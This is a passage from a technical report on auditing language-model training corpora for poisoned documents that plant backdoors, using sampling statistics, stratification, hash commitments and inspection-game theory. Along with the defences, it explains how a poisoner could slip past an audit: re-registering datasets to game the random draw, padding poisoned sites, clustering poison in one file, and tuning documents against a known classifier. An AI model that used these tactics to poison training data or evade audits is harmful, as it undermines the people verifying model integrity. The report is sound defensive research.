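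But a poisoner may need fewer documents at this stage. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments described earlier, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough in datasets of up to 100,000. To catch at least one of 50 in a dataset that large, the auditor has to inspect about 5,800 examples, which takes close to 100 hours. That is still practical, and for many datasets of this size it would be reasonable to read everything. A consortium that has the budget for only one careful human audit would get far more assurance about poisoning by auditing its post-training data than its pretraining corpus, although a clean result would not show whether the pretraining data is poisoned.

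### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the auditor checks a million documents drawn at random and finds no poisoned ones. The auditor can then say with 95% confidence only that the corpus contains fewer than about 30,000 poisoned documents. This does not show that the corpus is probably clean, because the limit is 120 times the number of poisoned documents the auditor was worried about.

The figure comes from solving the same formula for d. With n fixed at one million, the largest number of poisoned documents that would still have a 5% chance of producing a clean sample is about 3N/n, or 3 × 10,000. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound* (2023) covers the same situation for industrial inspectors who have found no defects, and it uses the hypergeometric distribution when the population is finite. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch,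 Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applies a version of the rule to surgery. If none of n patients has had a certain complication, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n, so a surgeon who hasn't seen it in 100 operations can't rule out a 3% risk.

| Sample size | Detection probability, 250 poisoned | Detection probability, 2,500 poisoned | Upper bound after a clean sample (95% confidence) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
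| 100,000 | 0.25% | 2.5% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 2.5% | 22% | 30,000 |
| 10 million | 22% | 92% | 3,000 |
| 100 million | 92% | over 99.99% | 298 |

The auditor can calculate the detection probability from the sampling plan before opening any documents, but can state the upper bound only if the sample turns out clean. PNNL's *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling (Discover Unacceptable Grid Cells)*, which a US national laboratory wrote for people testing buildings for contamination, gives separate wording for each. Before sampling, the inspector may say that if at least 1% of the area is contaminated, the plan has a 95% chance of finding some. After a clean result, the inspector may say with 95% confidence that at least 99% of the area is acceptable.

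A weak audit can sound strong if it reports a confidence level without the number of poisoned documents that level applies to. If a random sample of one million documents from a corpus of 10 billion contains no poisoned documents, the auditors can be 95% confident that the corpus contains fewer than 30,000. But if the corpus contained 250, the same audit would still have come back clean 97.5% of the time.

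As in the warehouse example, the probability that the corpus has fewer than 30,000 poisoned documents depends partly on how likely poisoning seemed before sampling. Even the careful wording therefore doesn't mean that this probability is 95%.

For example, a member state might initially think there is a 10% chance that someone has planted 250 poisoned documents and a 90% chance that there are none. A clean sample of one million documents should lower its 10% estimate only to 9.8%. A clean sample of ten million would lower it to 8.0%, and one of 119 million to about 0.6%. If the member state had started at 50%, its estimate would still be about 5% after a clean sample of 119 million.

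Some statisticians use a starting probability that is meant to be neutral so they don't have to choose one themselves. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues against this when nothing has yet been found, because different "neutral" choices can give conflicting advice. It also warns that cautious upper bounds may backfire when people use them in later decisions. A consortium would make this mistake if it treated 30,000 as its best estimate of the poison count. The sample is evidence that the count probably isn't much higher than 30,000, but it gives no reason to think the count is close to that number.

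### Conditions for a valid draw

The formula assumes that the set of poisoned documents was fixed before the random sample was drawn. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) states this condition when it uses the same formula to check whether a contractor has fine-tuned a model as agreed. There, the inspector draws training steps instead of documents. Drawing 10 of 200 steps gives a 22.8% chance of hitting at least one of five bad steps, but only if the contractor could not rewrite the records after learning which steps the inspector would open.

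Contributors can commit to a fixed set of documents by publishing a hash of each one. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing one character of the file gives a completely different string. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a developer who combines the hashes of all the training examples into a single short value, and attaches a list of the data's sources and the code that processed it. If any example later changed, the data would no longer match that value.

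Karamuk and colleagues built a system, NoCherry, that publishes the fingerprints as a list. The list takes about 67 bytes per item, which would come to 670 gigabytes for the reference corpus. They say its size is the main obstacle to using their method on larger datasets, and they plan a more compact version.

If a contributor can predict which documents will be sampled, it can put the poison elsewhere. If the auditor draws the sample in private, the contributor may suspect that the auditor chose documents to embarrass it. A randomness beacon, a public service that issues fresh random numbers on a schedule, addresses both problems. NIST, the US standards agency, lists selecting officials for financial audits among the uses of such beacons. In NoCherry, the data holder registers fingerprints of its data with several independent servers, and a number that the beacon issues a few seconds later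 determines the sample. Anyone can then repeat the calculation and check that the right items were opened. The draw is fair as long as at least one of the required servers is honest and not too many of the beacon's operators collude.

A cheat could still register many slightly different versions of the same dataset, wait to see which documents the beacon picks from each, and present only a version whose sample avoids the poison. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that with ten bad items among 1,000 and a 10% sample, five secret attempts raise the chance of escape from 35% to 88%. In the reference case, five attempts would raise it from 5% to 23% even with 119 million inspections, and fourteen would make escape more likely than not. To prevent this, they propose agreeing on a name for the audit in advance and having the servers refuse a second registration under it. This should be easier in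 a consortium of five governments than on the open internet, where a cheat can keep inventing new identities.

The contributor must hand over every document that the draw selects, or the audit can fail. A sample of 119 million documents from the reference corpus contains only about three poisoned ones on average. A contributor that could withhold three documents, citing privacy or a corrupted disk, would have a good chance of passing with about 247 other poisoned documents still in the corpus.

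When election auditors draw a ballot that nobody can find, they count it in the way that casts the most doubt on the reported result. *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (2012) shows that the audit remains valid if they do this only for the missing ballots they draw, rather than for every ballot that might be missing. Karamuk and colleagues likewise recommend counting an unopened item as a failure.

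Strictly applying the rule that a missing document counts as poison would cause false alarms in a training corpus. If accidents had destroyed one document in a million, a sample of 119 million would contain about 119 missing documents. The consortium could avoid most of these false alarms by having every contributor deposit a complete copy of its documents with the auditor, or in a jointly guarded store, before the draw.

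**Drawing documents one at a time.** Developers keep large corpora in files that each hold many thousands of documents, so an auditor might find it convenient to pick whole files at random. This works about as well as picking single documents if the poison is scattered through the corpus. But a poisoner who controls the order of the documents can put all 250 poisoned documents in one file, and inspecting 1.2% of the files then gives only a 1.2% chance of finding it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which applies the formula to blocks of fine-tuning computation, cautiously assumes that poisoned examples fill as few blocks as possible.

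A random sample covers only the documents on the list it is drawn from, so a contributor or developer could leave the poisoned ones off the list and add them when training starts. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) studies how a developer could prove which data produced a given set of weights. In one method, the developer commits in advance to the random seed that training will use. Another helps a verifier test whether a particular document was used, because a model temporarily fits recent training data unusually well. The methods caught a wide variety of attempted deceptions in experiments, but finding 250 unlisted documents among 10 billion would be far harder.

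## Does dividing the sample by contributor or source help?

Dividing the sample by contributor barely changes the chance of finding one of the 250 poisoned documents, provided the auditor inspects the same fraction of every contributor's data. If the fractions differ, a poisoner who knows them can make the audit much weaker. Dividing the sample is still useful because it lets the auditor report on each contributor separately.

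Statisticians call this stratified sampling. The sampler splits a population into non-overlapping groups, called strata, that together cover everything, then draws an independent sample from each (Cochran, *Sampling Techniques*, 1977). In the reference case, the obvious strata are the five contributors.

Suppose stratum h has N_h documents, d_h of them poisoned, and the auditor inspects n_h. By the formula for uniform sampling, the sample from that stratum misses all of its poison with probability of about (1 − n_h/N_h)^(d_h). The audit as a whole fails only if all five samples miss. The draws are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

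β ≈ (1 − n_A/N_A)^(d_A) × (1 − n_B/N_B)^(d_B) × … × (1 − n_E/N_E)^(d_E)

Proportional allocation samples the same fraction, n/N, of every contributor's documents. All five brackets are then equal, the exponents add up to d, and the product is (1 − n/N)^d, the same as for uniform sampling. Inspecting 1.19% of each contributor's documents, 119 million in all, gives a 95% detection probability wherever the poison is.

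Stratifying changes so little because a uniform sample of this size is already almost proportional. It would usually include about 596,000 of E's documents, give or take 1,500. Stratifying makes a slight difference in a small population. If the warehouse's 1,000 items are in two rooms of 500 and the inspector takes 50 from each, the miss probability is 11.6% when all 20 bad items are in one room and 11.9% when each room has ten. For a uniform sample of 100, it is also 11.9%.

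### Why surveys gain more from stratification

Surveys often stratify to estimate a total or an average more precisely, and the gain can be large. Cochran's example is the 1930 population of 64 large American cities, about 19.6 million people. An estimate from a random sample of 24 cities has a standard error (the typical size of its error) of about 2.4 million. Sampling the 16 largest cities separately from the other 48, in proportion to the number of cities in each group, cuts this to 1.4 million, and taking 12 cities from each group cuts it to 1.0 million. The largest cities differ most from one another, and stratifying keeps the estimate from depending on how many of them the sample happens to include.

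For a share, such as the proportion of documents that are poisoned, Klaassen and Lenstra (2008), in *Why stratification may hurt, & how much*, give a formula for the gain. Let p be the share in the whole population and p_h the share in stratum h. If the sampler may draw the same item twice, an estimate from a uniform sample has variance p(1 − p)/n, and proportional stratification reduces that by

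(1/n) × the sum over strata of (N_h/N)(p_h − p)²

Stratifying reduces the variance substantially when the share of poisoned documents differs greatly between strata. With 250 poisoned documents, the shares can't differ that much. Even if all 250 came from stratum E, only one in 200,000 of its documents would be poisoned, and stratifying would remove about five millionths of the variance.

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026), which concerns checking AI classifiers for mistakes, presents stratification as a way to reduce the variance of an estimated error rate. An auditor who needs to find a single poisoned document is concerned instead with each poisoned document's chance of selection, which is still 1.19% under proportional allocation.

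### The least-sampled contributor sets the guarantee

The auditor could choose unequal fractions instead. To see what this does to the worst case, let f_min be the smallest of the five sampling fractions. A poisoned document in stratum h escapes the sample with probability 1 − f_h, which is never more than 1 − f_min. The chance that all d of them escape therefore can't exceed (1 − f_min)^d. A poisoner can reach that ceiling by putting every poisoned document in the stratum with the smallest fraction, as long as the stratum has room for them. So the detection probability that the auditor can guarantee is

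1 − (1 − f_min)^d

The five sampling fractions average n/N when weighted by stratum size. The smallest can't be larger than this average, and equals it only if all five are the same. Equal fractions therefore give the best guarantee possible with a sample of n documents. This is also true if the poisoner is a contributor who can reach only their own data, since the auditor doesn't know which contributor to suspect.

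Governments might find it fairer to inspect the same number of documents from each member. The table compares this with inspecting the same fraction of each member's documents, using 119 million inspections in both cases. Each detection probability assumes that all 250 poisoned documents came from the contributor in that row.

| Contributor | Sample at equal fractions | Detection probability | Sample at equal numbers | Detection probability |
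| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 59.6 million | 95% | 23.8 million | 70% |
| B | 35.7 million | 95% | 23.8 million | 86% |
| C | 17.9 million | 95% | 23.8 million | 98% |
| D | 5.4 million | 95% | 23.8 million | over 99.99% |
| E | 596,000 | 95% | 23.8 million | over 99.99% |

With equal numbers, the auditor would read nearly half of E's documents but less than 0.5% of A's, and the guarantee for the whole corpus would fall to 70%.

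Keeping the fractions secret doesn't solve this. Suppose the auditor tosses a coin to decide whether to use all 119 million inspections on A's half of the corpus or on the half that the other four supplied. If the poison is in the chosen half, the audit detects it with a probability of 99.8%, but there is a 50% chance that it is in the other half, so the overall detection probability is about 50%. Doubling the inspections in one half raises the detection probability there by less than 5 percentage points, while inspecting nothing in the other half lowers it there from 95% to zero.

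The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 1982), which checks that states aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, addressed the same problem in its *Safeguards Technical Manual*. The manual calculates sample sizes for a fuel plant in two ways. One applies the single-stratum formula to each of seven strata, as if all the missing uranium came from that stratum. The other treats the inspection as a game in which the inspector chooses sample sizes to maximize the chance of detection, given that the diverter will try to minimize it. The two methods give nearly the same sample sizes, such as 470 and 479 containers for one stratum, and 475 and 477 for another.

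But those two strata have 12,000 and 47,760 containers, so the IAEA samples a different fraction of each. Each container holds 20 kilograms of uranium in the smaller stratum and 5 kilograms in the larger. To get 1,500 kilograms, a thief would have to empty 75 of the 20-kilogram containers or 300 of the 5-kilogram ones. At equal sampling fractions, an inspector would be less likely to check one of the 75. Equal fractions are best for a training corpus only if a poisoned document is equally harmful in every stratum. Pages that are repeated during training need correspondingly higher fractions.

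The IAEA's sample sizes don't depend on the cost of an inspection once the inspector has fixed the amount to detect and the detection probability. In a consortium with many languages, documents in C's language might need scarce and expensive translators. Reading a smaller fraction of them for that reason would lower the guarantee for the whole corpus.

### A separate result for each contributor

If a contributor supplied 250 poisoned documents, an auditor must inspect 1.19% of that contributor's documents to have a 95% chance of sampling at least one of them. This is about 596,000 documents for E and 59.6 million for A. The 250 poisoned documents would be one in 200,000 of E's documents and one in 20 million of A's.

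These separate results may matter as much to a consortium as the overall one. Avenhaus and Canty (1996), in *Attributes Sampling*, discuss inspectors who check what a state has reported under a treaty. They argue that certifying legal behaviour is as important as detecting illegal behaviour, especially in international affairs. At one minute per document, a team of ten could examine E's data and certify it in about six months, but would need about 50 years to do the same for A.

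If all five samples are clean, the auditor can be 95% confident that any one contributor supplied no more than about 250 poisoned documents. The five bounds add up to 1,250, but the auditor can't be 95% confident that all five hold at once. *Inference about binary populations from stratified samples* describes a correction called Wright's method, which raises the confidence level for each contributor to about 99% so that all five bounds hold together 95% of the time. Each bound then rises to 382, and their sum to 1,910.

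That bound is valid but weaker than it needs to be. The same notes describe a better method, which rejects a given number of bad items only if the observed result is too unlikely under every way of dividing them among the strata. When the same fraction of each stratum is sampled, every division of 250 poisoned documents gives a 5% chance of five clean samples. The upper bound for the whole corpus is therefore about 250, the same as after a uniform sample.

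### Leaving out one's own data

A member that trusts its own documents can skip them, which saves the large contributors far more than the small ones.

| Member running the audit | Documents it must inspect from the others | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 59.6 million | 50% |
| B | 83.4 million | 30% |
| C | 101 million | 15% |
| D | 114 million | 4.5% |
| E | 118.5 million | 0.5% |

Member A could instead use all 119 million inspections on the other four members' data. That would raise its chance of detecting 250 poisoned documents there from 95% to 99.8%.

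However, a state can trust its own officials and still have poisoned data, because outsiders can plant text on web pages that it collects. If outsiders had spread 250 poisoned pages across the corpus in proportion to the size of each part, 125 would be in A's data. An audit that inspected 1.19% of everyone else's documents would have a 78% chance of finding at least one of the other 125. If outsiders had put all 250 in A's data, the audit would find none of them.

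### Poison from several contributors at once

Two or more contributors might split the poison so that each supplies only a little. Suppose A and B supply 100 poisoned documents each and E supplies 50. At a 1.19% sampling fraction, the samples from A and B each have a 30% chance of missing all the poison, and E's has a 55% chance. An inspector responsible for E alone would probably find nothing. But the audit fails only if all three samples miss, which has a probability of 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.55, or about 5%. The probability would be the same if one contributor supplied all 250 documents, so the poisoners gain nothing by splitting them if the auditor pools the results.

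The IAEA's manual also gives a numerical example of this, in which a diverter takes 600 kilograms of uranium from each of two strata and 300 kilograms from three others. The inspector has a 30% chance of missing the loss in each of the two main strata, but only a 4.4% chance of missing it in all five.

Splitting a diversion across strata can help a diverter who can also choose how much to take from each item. Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, searched for the diverter's best plan in an invented but realistic uranium enrichment plant. The detection probability was at least 13.2% if the diverter used only one stratum, but combining two strata could lower it to 11.2%. In the best plan, the diverter took 59.8 kilograms of uranium-235 from the enriched stock, where each cylinder held 60 kilograms, and the rest from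 depleted uranium. Taking everything from the enriched stock would have required tampering with a second cylinder. In a plutonium example, splitting reduced the lowest detection probability from 90.8% to 84.6%.

At least while the inspector recognises every poisoned document, the poisoner gains no advantage from how they divide the documents among the contributors. Each document has a 1.19% chance of selection whether it is in A's data or B's.

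### Data that nobody may open

Some members might contribute documents that foreigners are not allowed to read, such as medical records, police files or company secrets. In the calculation, these form a stratum with a sampling fraction of zero. Their factor in the miss probability is (1 − 0)^(d_h), which equals 1 no matter how many poisoned documents the stratum contains.

Suppose D closes its 450 million documents to inspectors. They are only 4.5% of the corpus, but the guarantee for the whole corpus falls from 95% to zero, because 250 poisoned documents could all be among them. Even checking every document from the other four contributors would not restore it. *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* (2013), which is about security checks, states the general rule that an inspector should never exclude an item that could be the bad one.

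The loss is this severe only if an attacker can target the closed data. If outsiders scattered 250 poisoned documents over the corpus at random, about 11 would land in D's part, and a 1.19% sample of the rest would still have a 94% chance of finding at least one of the others. An auditor could report 94% for outsiders who place documents at random, but would have to report zero for D itself or for an outsider who knew which data was closed.

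Limited access doesn't help much. If D let inspectors open 450,000 documents of their choice, or 0.1%, the guarantee would rise from zero to 22%. Reaching 95% would mean opening 5.4 million documents, the same number as if D had no secrets. D might allow that on its own premises, with inspectors it has vetted. Otherwise the consortium could train without D's closed documents, or accept a result that covers 95.5% of the corpus and disclose that limit. In a project like the AI Alliance's Tapestry, every site would be a closed stratum unless it admitted inspectors.

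### One page from every website

An auditor could also stratify by source. For web pages, the natural source is the registered domain, such as example.org. Common Crawl reports that its May 2026 release has 2.16 billion pages from 33.9 million registered domains, an average of 64 pages per domain. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) gives nearly the same average, with 2.10 billion pages from 33.6 million domains. A real audit would sample from the pages left after filtering, but the raw release is enough to compare the methods.

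A uniform sample of about 25.7 million pages from the May release has a 95% chance of including at least one of 250 poisoned pages. The auditor could instead draw one random page from each domain, for a total of 33.9 million pages. That is 32% more pages to check, and the chance of including a poisoned page depends heavily on which domains the poisoned pages are in.

| Location of the 250 poisoned pages | Uniform sample of 25.7 million | One page per domain |
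| --- | --- | --- |
| One domain with no other pages | 95% | 100% |
| One domain with 1,000 pages | 95% | 25% |
| One domain with 1 million pages | 95% | 0.025% |
| 250 domains with 64 pages, one poisoned page on each | 95% | 98% |
| 250 domains with 1,000 pages, one on each | 95% | 22% |
| 250 domains with 10,000 pages, one on each | 95% | 2.5% |

Sampling one page from every domain is certain to catch any domain, however small, whose pages are all poisoned, but a uniform sample can miss one. If training repeated pages so often that 36 poisoned pages were enough for a backdoor, and those 36 made up one small website, a uniform sample of 25.7 million pages would have only a 35% chance of including any of them.

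Sampling one page per domain works poorly for large domains. A page on a site with 10,000 pages has a one in 10,000 chance of selection, so poison spread thinly over large sites will probably go undetected. The worst-case rule applies here too, with the largest domain as the least-sampled stratum. A poisoner who owns a small domain with 250 poisoned pages could easily exploit this weakness by adding 750 harmless ones, which would cut the detection probability from 100% to 25%.

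If the poisoner poisons pages uniformly at random, drawing one page per domain works exactly as well as a uniform sample of 33.9 million pages, and both have a 98% probability of detection. A random page is more likely to be on a large site, where its chance of being sampled is low, but the much higher chances on small sites make up for this. Averaged over all pages, the chance of being sampled is 33.9 million divided by 2.16 billion, or 1.57%, under both methods.

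Drawing 1.19% of the pages on every domain, and never fewer than one, would keep the 95% probability of finding at least one of 250 poisoned pages wherever they are, and would be certain to draw a poisoned page from any wholly poisoned domain. It would take at most about 60 million pages, a little over twice the uniform sample. Whether this is worth the extra work depends on how likely a poisoner is to use a whole website without padding it with clean pages.

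The auditor also has to decide what counts as one source. The May release covers 41.4 million hosts, which are the full site names in addresses, such as news.example.org and shop.example.org. If a blogging platform gives each writer a separate host name, thousands of blogs may share one registered domain. Drawing one page per domain would then sample only one page from the entire platform. Drawing one page per host would require 41.4 million pages, but the sample would be certain to include a poisoned page from any wholly poisoned blog.

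### Whole files

Picking whole files is also risky with web archives, because all the poison may sit in one file. Common Crawl packs the pages of the May release into 100,000 files, averaging 21,600 pages each. Reading 1,191 whole files would take as much work as reading the uniform sample of 25.7 million pages, but if all the poison were in one file, the audit would have only a 1.19% chance of finding it.

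The probability of detection depends on how many files contain poison, not on how many pages are poisoned. For k such files, it is about 1 − (1 − 0.0119)^k. That is 11% for ten files, 45% for 50, and 95% only if each of the 250 poisoned pages is in a different file. To guarantee a 95% chance of detection against a poisoner who can fill a single file, the auditor would have to read 95,000 of the 100,000 files.

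Treating each file as a stratum avoids this. The auditor opens all 100,000 files and draws about 257 pages from each. The total is again 25.7 million pages, but the 95% guarantee now holds even if all the poison is in one file. If opening every file is too slow, the consortium can shuffle the pages before packing them into files, using public random numbers issued after the contributors have committed to their data. A poisoner then can't control which pages end up together, so a random sample of whole files is as good as a uniform random sample of pages.

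## How much does risk-weighted sampling save if the poisoner anticipates it?

Suppose a program could rank the 10 billion documents in the reference case so that half the poison fell in the most suspicious 1%. An auditor who sampled only from that 1% would need about 2.4 million inspections, instead of 119 million, for a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned document. But the audit would miss a poisoner who kept every poisoned document out of that 1%. A reasonable compromise is to draw a small part of the sample from the suspicious documents and the rest uniformly from the whole dataset.

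The calculation needs one new term. A document's inclusion probability, written π_i for document i, is its chance of ending up in the sample. In a uniform sample every π_i equals n/N. In risk-weighted sampling the auditor raises π_i for suspicious documents and lowers it for the others, and the π_i still add up to n, the number of documents the auditor can afford to inspect. If the auditor decides on each document independently, as if tossing a differently weighted coin for each one, the miss probability is

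β = (1 − π_1) × (1 − π_2) × … × (1 − π_d)

with one factor for each of the d poisoned documents. When all the π_i are equal, this becomes the formula for uniform sampling.

### What a good score saves

A risk score is a program's estimate of how suspicious a document looks. In the example, the most suspicious 1% is 100 million documents and contains 125 of the 250 poisoned ones. An auditor who samples only from those 100 million needs to inspect 1 − 0.05^(1/125), or 2.37%, of them for a 95% detection probability. At a minute each, the 2.4 million inspections would take about 20 working years instead of nearly 1,000. The auditor can ignore the other 125 poisoned documents because finding one is enough.

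The saving is about fiftyfold because a hundredth of the corpus contains half the poison, making poison 50 times as common there as in the corpus overall. The saving is smaller when the risk scores are weaker.

| Poisoned documents in the most suspicious 1% | Inspections there for 95% detection |
| --- | --- |
| 125 | 2.4 million |
| 25 | 11.3 million |
| 5 | 45 million |
| 1 | 95 million |
| 0 | impossible |

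Even five would be enough to beat uniform sampling, and chance alone would put two or three there. But a poisoner who knows how the score works can choose the case in the last row.

### A poisoner who avoids the suspicious documents

*Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) examined this problem in airport security, where a US system gave each passenger a secret threat score and marked the highest scorers for a closer search. In the paper's example, an airport has enough staff to search 8% of passengers. If it picks them all at random, a terrorist has an 8% chance of being searched, whatever he does. If it searches the 6% with the highest scores and another 2% at random, a terrorist who knows that his score is low has only a 2% chance.

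Keeping the profile secret doesn't prevent this, because passengers know whether they were searched. A terrorist group can send its members on harmless flights, see who isn't searched, and use one of those members for the attack.

A poisoner can do much the same with documents. If the auditor uses a public classifier, the poisoner can run drafts through a copy of it and rewrite them until they score low. A contributor who sees which documents inspectors open can also learn what they look for and use that knowledge in the next audit. Depositing a complete copy of the data with the auditor before the draw keeps the contributor from seeing which documents are opened.

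A mixed plan is the audit equivalent of the airport's 6% and 2%. Suppose the auditor can inspect 20 million documents and draws half of them uniformly from the whole corpus and half from the most suspicious 1%. A document outside that 1% has only a one in 1,000 chance of being inspected. If all 250 poisoned documents are outside it, the audit has a 1 − 0.999^250, or 22%, chance of detecting at least one, compared with 39% for a uniform sample of 20 million. But if the score works as hoped and 125 of the poisoned documents fall inside the 1%, each has a 10% chance of selection from the targeted half alone, and the chance of missing all 125 is about two in a million.

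The auditor doesn't have to split the inspections evenly.

| Uniform inspections | Inspections in the most suspicious 1% | Detection if the poisoner avoids that 1% | Detection if half the poison is there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 million | none | 39% | 39% |
| 18 million | 2 million | 36% | 95% |
| 15 million | 5 million | 31% | 99.9% |
| 10 million | 10 million | 22% | over 99.99% |
| none | 20 million | 0% | over 99.99% |

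The first 2 million targeted inspections provide nearly all the benefit, gaining about 55 percentage points if the score is right and losing about 3 in the worst case. The next 8 million can gain at most 5 points and lose another 14 in the worst case.

### How to choose the split

An auditor could base the split on how likely the score is to work. Moving 2 million of the 20 million inspections to the suspicious documents raises the average detection probability if there is more than about a 5% chance that those documents contain half the poison. Moving 10 million, for an even split, raises it further only if that chance is above about 73%. It's hard to see how anyone could be that confident against a government that has had years to prepare.

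These averages treat the two columns as the only possibilities, and an auditor who has guaranteed a detection probability can't rely on an average anyway. That auditor should first draw a uniform sample big enough to meet the guarantee and then add a targeted one. Adding 2.4 million inspections in the suspicious 1% to a uniform sample of 119 million increases the work by only 2% and, if the score is right, cuts the miss probability from 5% to 0.25%.

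A well-known result about profiling also favours modest weights, though for a different reason. Press, in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, considers screeners looking for one wrongdoer among N people. Person j is the wrongdoer with probability p_j, and each check picks person j with probability q_j. The screeners keep no record of their checks, so they may check the same person many times. If person j is the wrongdoer, finding them takes 1/q_j checks on average, so the overall average is the sum of p_j/q_j over everyone. If the screeners check people in proportion to suspicion, q_j equals p_j and the sum is N. This is no better than choosing people at random, because the screeners keep rechecking suspicious but innocent people. The sum is smallest when q_j is proportional to the square root of p_j.

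In the reference case, if the score is right, a document in the suspicious 1% is 99 times as likely to be poisoned as one outside it. Press's rule would make it about ten times as likely to be picked, which puts 9% of the checks in that 1%. This is close to the 18 million and 2 million split above, but the agreement is partly luck, because an auditor keeps a list of the documents already read and doesn't reread them. If the poisoner weren't trying to evade the score, the most efficient method would be to read documents in order of suspicion, starting with the most suspicious. An auditor should avoid this because the poisoner can react.

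### What would justify trusting a score?

Press's rule also requires accurate probabilities, which Scientific American's *Face Value* called "a tall order". The airport system could at least look for patterns in records of past terrorist plots, but someone building a score for training data has mostly laboratory examples. A score that picks out the gibberish documents from the 250-document experiment may be useless against well-written programming tutorials.

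The best evidence would be that the score measures something the attack can't do without. In the example of the ministry's login software, the poisoned tutorials must keep pairing the project's name with the same flaw, or the model won't learn the connection. A score based on rare names recurring beside similar code in otherwise unrelated documents would be hard to evade without weakening the backdoor. But a corpus of 10 billion documents also contains a great many harmless names that recur in a few hundred places, and these could easily fill the top 1%.

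A consortium can also test a score directly by giving it to a skilled team and asking them to write 200 poisoned documents that avoid a high ranking. It could then train a small model to check that the poison still works, and count how many documents rank in the top 1%. If 100 do, it seems reasonable to assume that half the poison will rank there, at least for opponents of similar skill. If none do, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1.5% on the true share, which is fewer than four documents in 250. Testing the score only on poison that wasn't written to evade it would make it look much better than it is.

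### What game theory says about published plans

Researchers have studied this kind of contest since the 1960s, when governments were looking for ways to verify arms control. Standard statistical tests don't account for someone arranging the data to defeat them. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) extends these tests to cases where an inspector with limited resources faces an inspected party who can manipulate the data to hide a violation. The usual solution is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own.

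Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, uses Munich's public transport as an example. If a ticket costs €3 and the fine for travelling without one is €60, checking 5% of passengers makes fare dodging cost as much, on average, as buying a ticket. Knowing the 5% figure doesn't help passengers if they can't tell when a check is coming. In 1997 Munich's treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check any tickets.

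Avenhaus also works out when an inspection deters a state from breaking a treaty. A state that weighs only its own gains and losses will comply if the miss probability is below

penalty / (penalty + gain)

where the gain is what it gets from an undetected violation and the penalty is what it loses if caught. If exposure would cost a contributor twice what a working backdoor would bring it, the audit needs a detection probability above one-third. With 20 million inspections, the all-uniform plan (39%) and the plan with 2 million targeted inspections (36%) would both deter a contributor who knows the score. An even split (22%) would not.

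The penalty may be small in practice, because a contributor can blame outsiders for any poison an inspector finds in its web pages. An outsider whom nobody can identify faces no penalty, so deterrence doesn't work on them.

Announcing a plan in advance can help the inspector. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses a game in which an inspector has fewer visits than there are periods in which a violation could happen. The inspected party sometimes cheats if the inspector follows a random schedule without announcing it. If the inspector publicly commits to the same random schedule, the inspected party acts legally as long as any visits remain, and the inspector does better.

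Security games apply similar ideas to guards and attackers. The defender commits to a random patrol, and the attacker studies the probabilities before choosing a target. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes two systems built this way, one that assigned checkpoints and bomb-sniffing dogs at Los Angeles International Airport and one that assigned armed marshals to flights.

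They also discuss whether the defender should plan differently if the attacker can't observe the probabilities. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the defender's best random strategy is the same either way. An audit is zero-sum if the auditor wants only to detect poison and the poisoner wants only to escape, and equal sampling fractions then give the best guarantee. The auditor can therefore publish a uniform plan without losing anything. Korzhyk and colleagues found that in games that aren't zero-sum, the best strategies for the two cases often differ when the attacker can hit several targets at once, as a poisoner with 250 documents does. That could matter if a consortium also cares about inspection costs or the harm from false accusations.

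Unequal weights can also still work when published if they reflect how much harm poison would do in each place, and not just how suspicious a document looks. Avenhaus notes that inspectors should put more effort where violations are more profitable. Sampling pages in proportion to how often training repeats them follows this principle. If the auditor inspects 1.19% of ordinary pages, a poisoner has about a 5% chance of escaping with 250 of them. The chance is about 4% with 36 pages that training uses seven times each, which give about the same total exposure, so knowing the weights is almost no help. If the weights are based on suspicion, a poisoner may be able to move to less suspicious documents and do just as much harm.

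In *Audit Games* (2013), Blocki, Christin and colleagues also let the auditor choose the size of the punishment. Their example is a hospital checking whether employees have looked at patients' records without good reason. The hospital chooses the probability of checking each access and the size of the fine for violations, but heavy fines also harm the hospital because they can create a fearful workplace. In this model the hospital can check only one access. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends it to several inspectors. Blocki and colleagues assume that the employee knows the plan, and compare audits to encryption methods, which should stay secure even when everyone knows how they work.

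More recent models come closer to a consortium's situation. McCann and Dahan (2025), in *Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources*, study an adversary who hides illegal items across locations of limited capacity, when neither side knows what resources the other has. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) models one auditor facing several different agents. Such a game may have several equilibria, some of them dishonest, and the paper's audit is designed to perform well even in the worst one. That seems the right standard for auditing five governments that distrust one another.

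### Who moves first?

An airport attacker can watch the guards before acting, but a training-data auditor can make the contributors go first. If the auditor chooses the sampling weights after the contributors have published hashes of their documents, the contributors can no longer move the poison in response. Souly and colleagues defend their decision to publish the 250-document result on related grounds, arguing that the attacker has to choose the poisoned samples first and the defender can then adapt the inspection of both the data and the trained model.

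Secret weights chosen after the documents are fixed are more useful to the auditor than published ones, because nobody can rewrite a page collected in 2024 to fool a classifier built in 2026. With 18 million uniform and 2 million targeted inspections, the detection probability is 36% if the poisoner knows the weights and may be 95% if the poisoner knows nothing about them. Even if the poisoner has an 80% chance of guessing the weights correctly, the average detection probability is 48%, higher than the 39% from an all-uniform plan.

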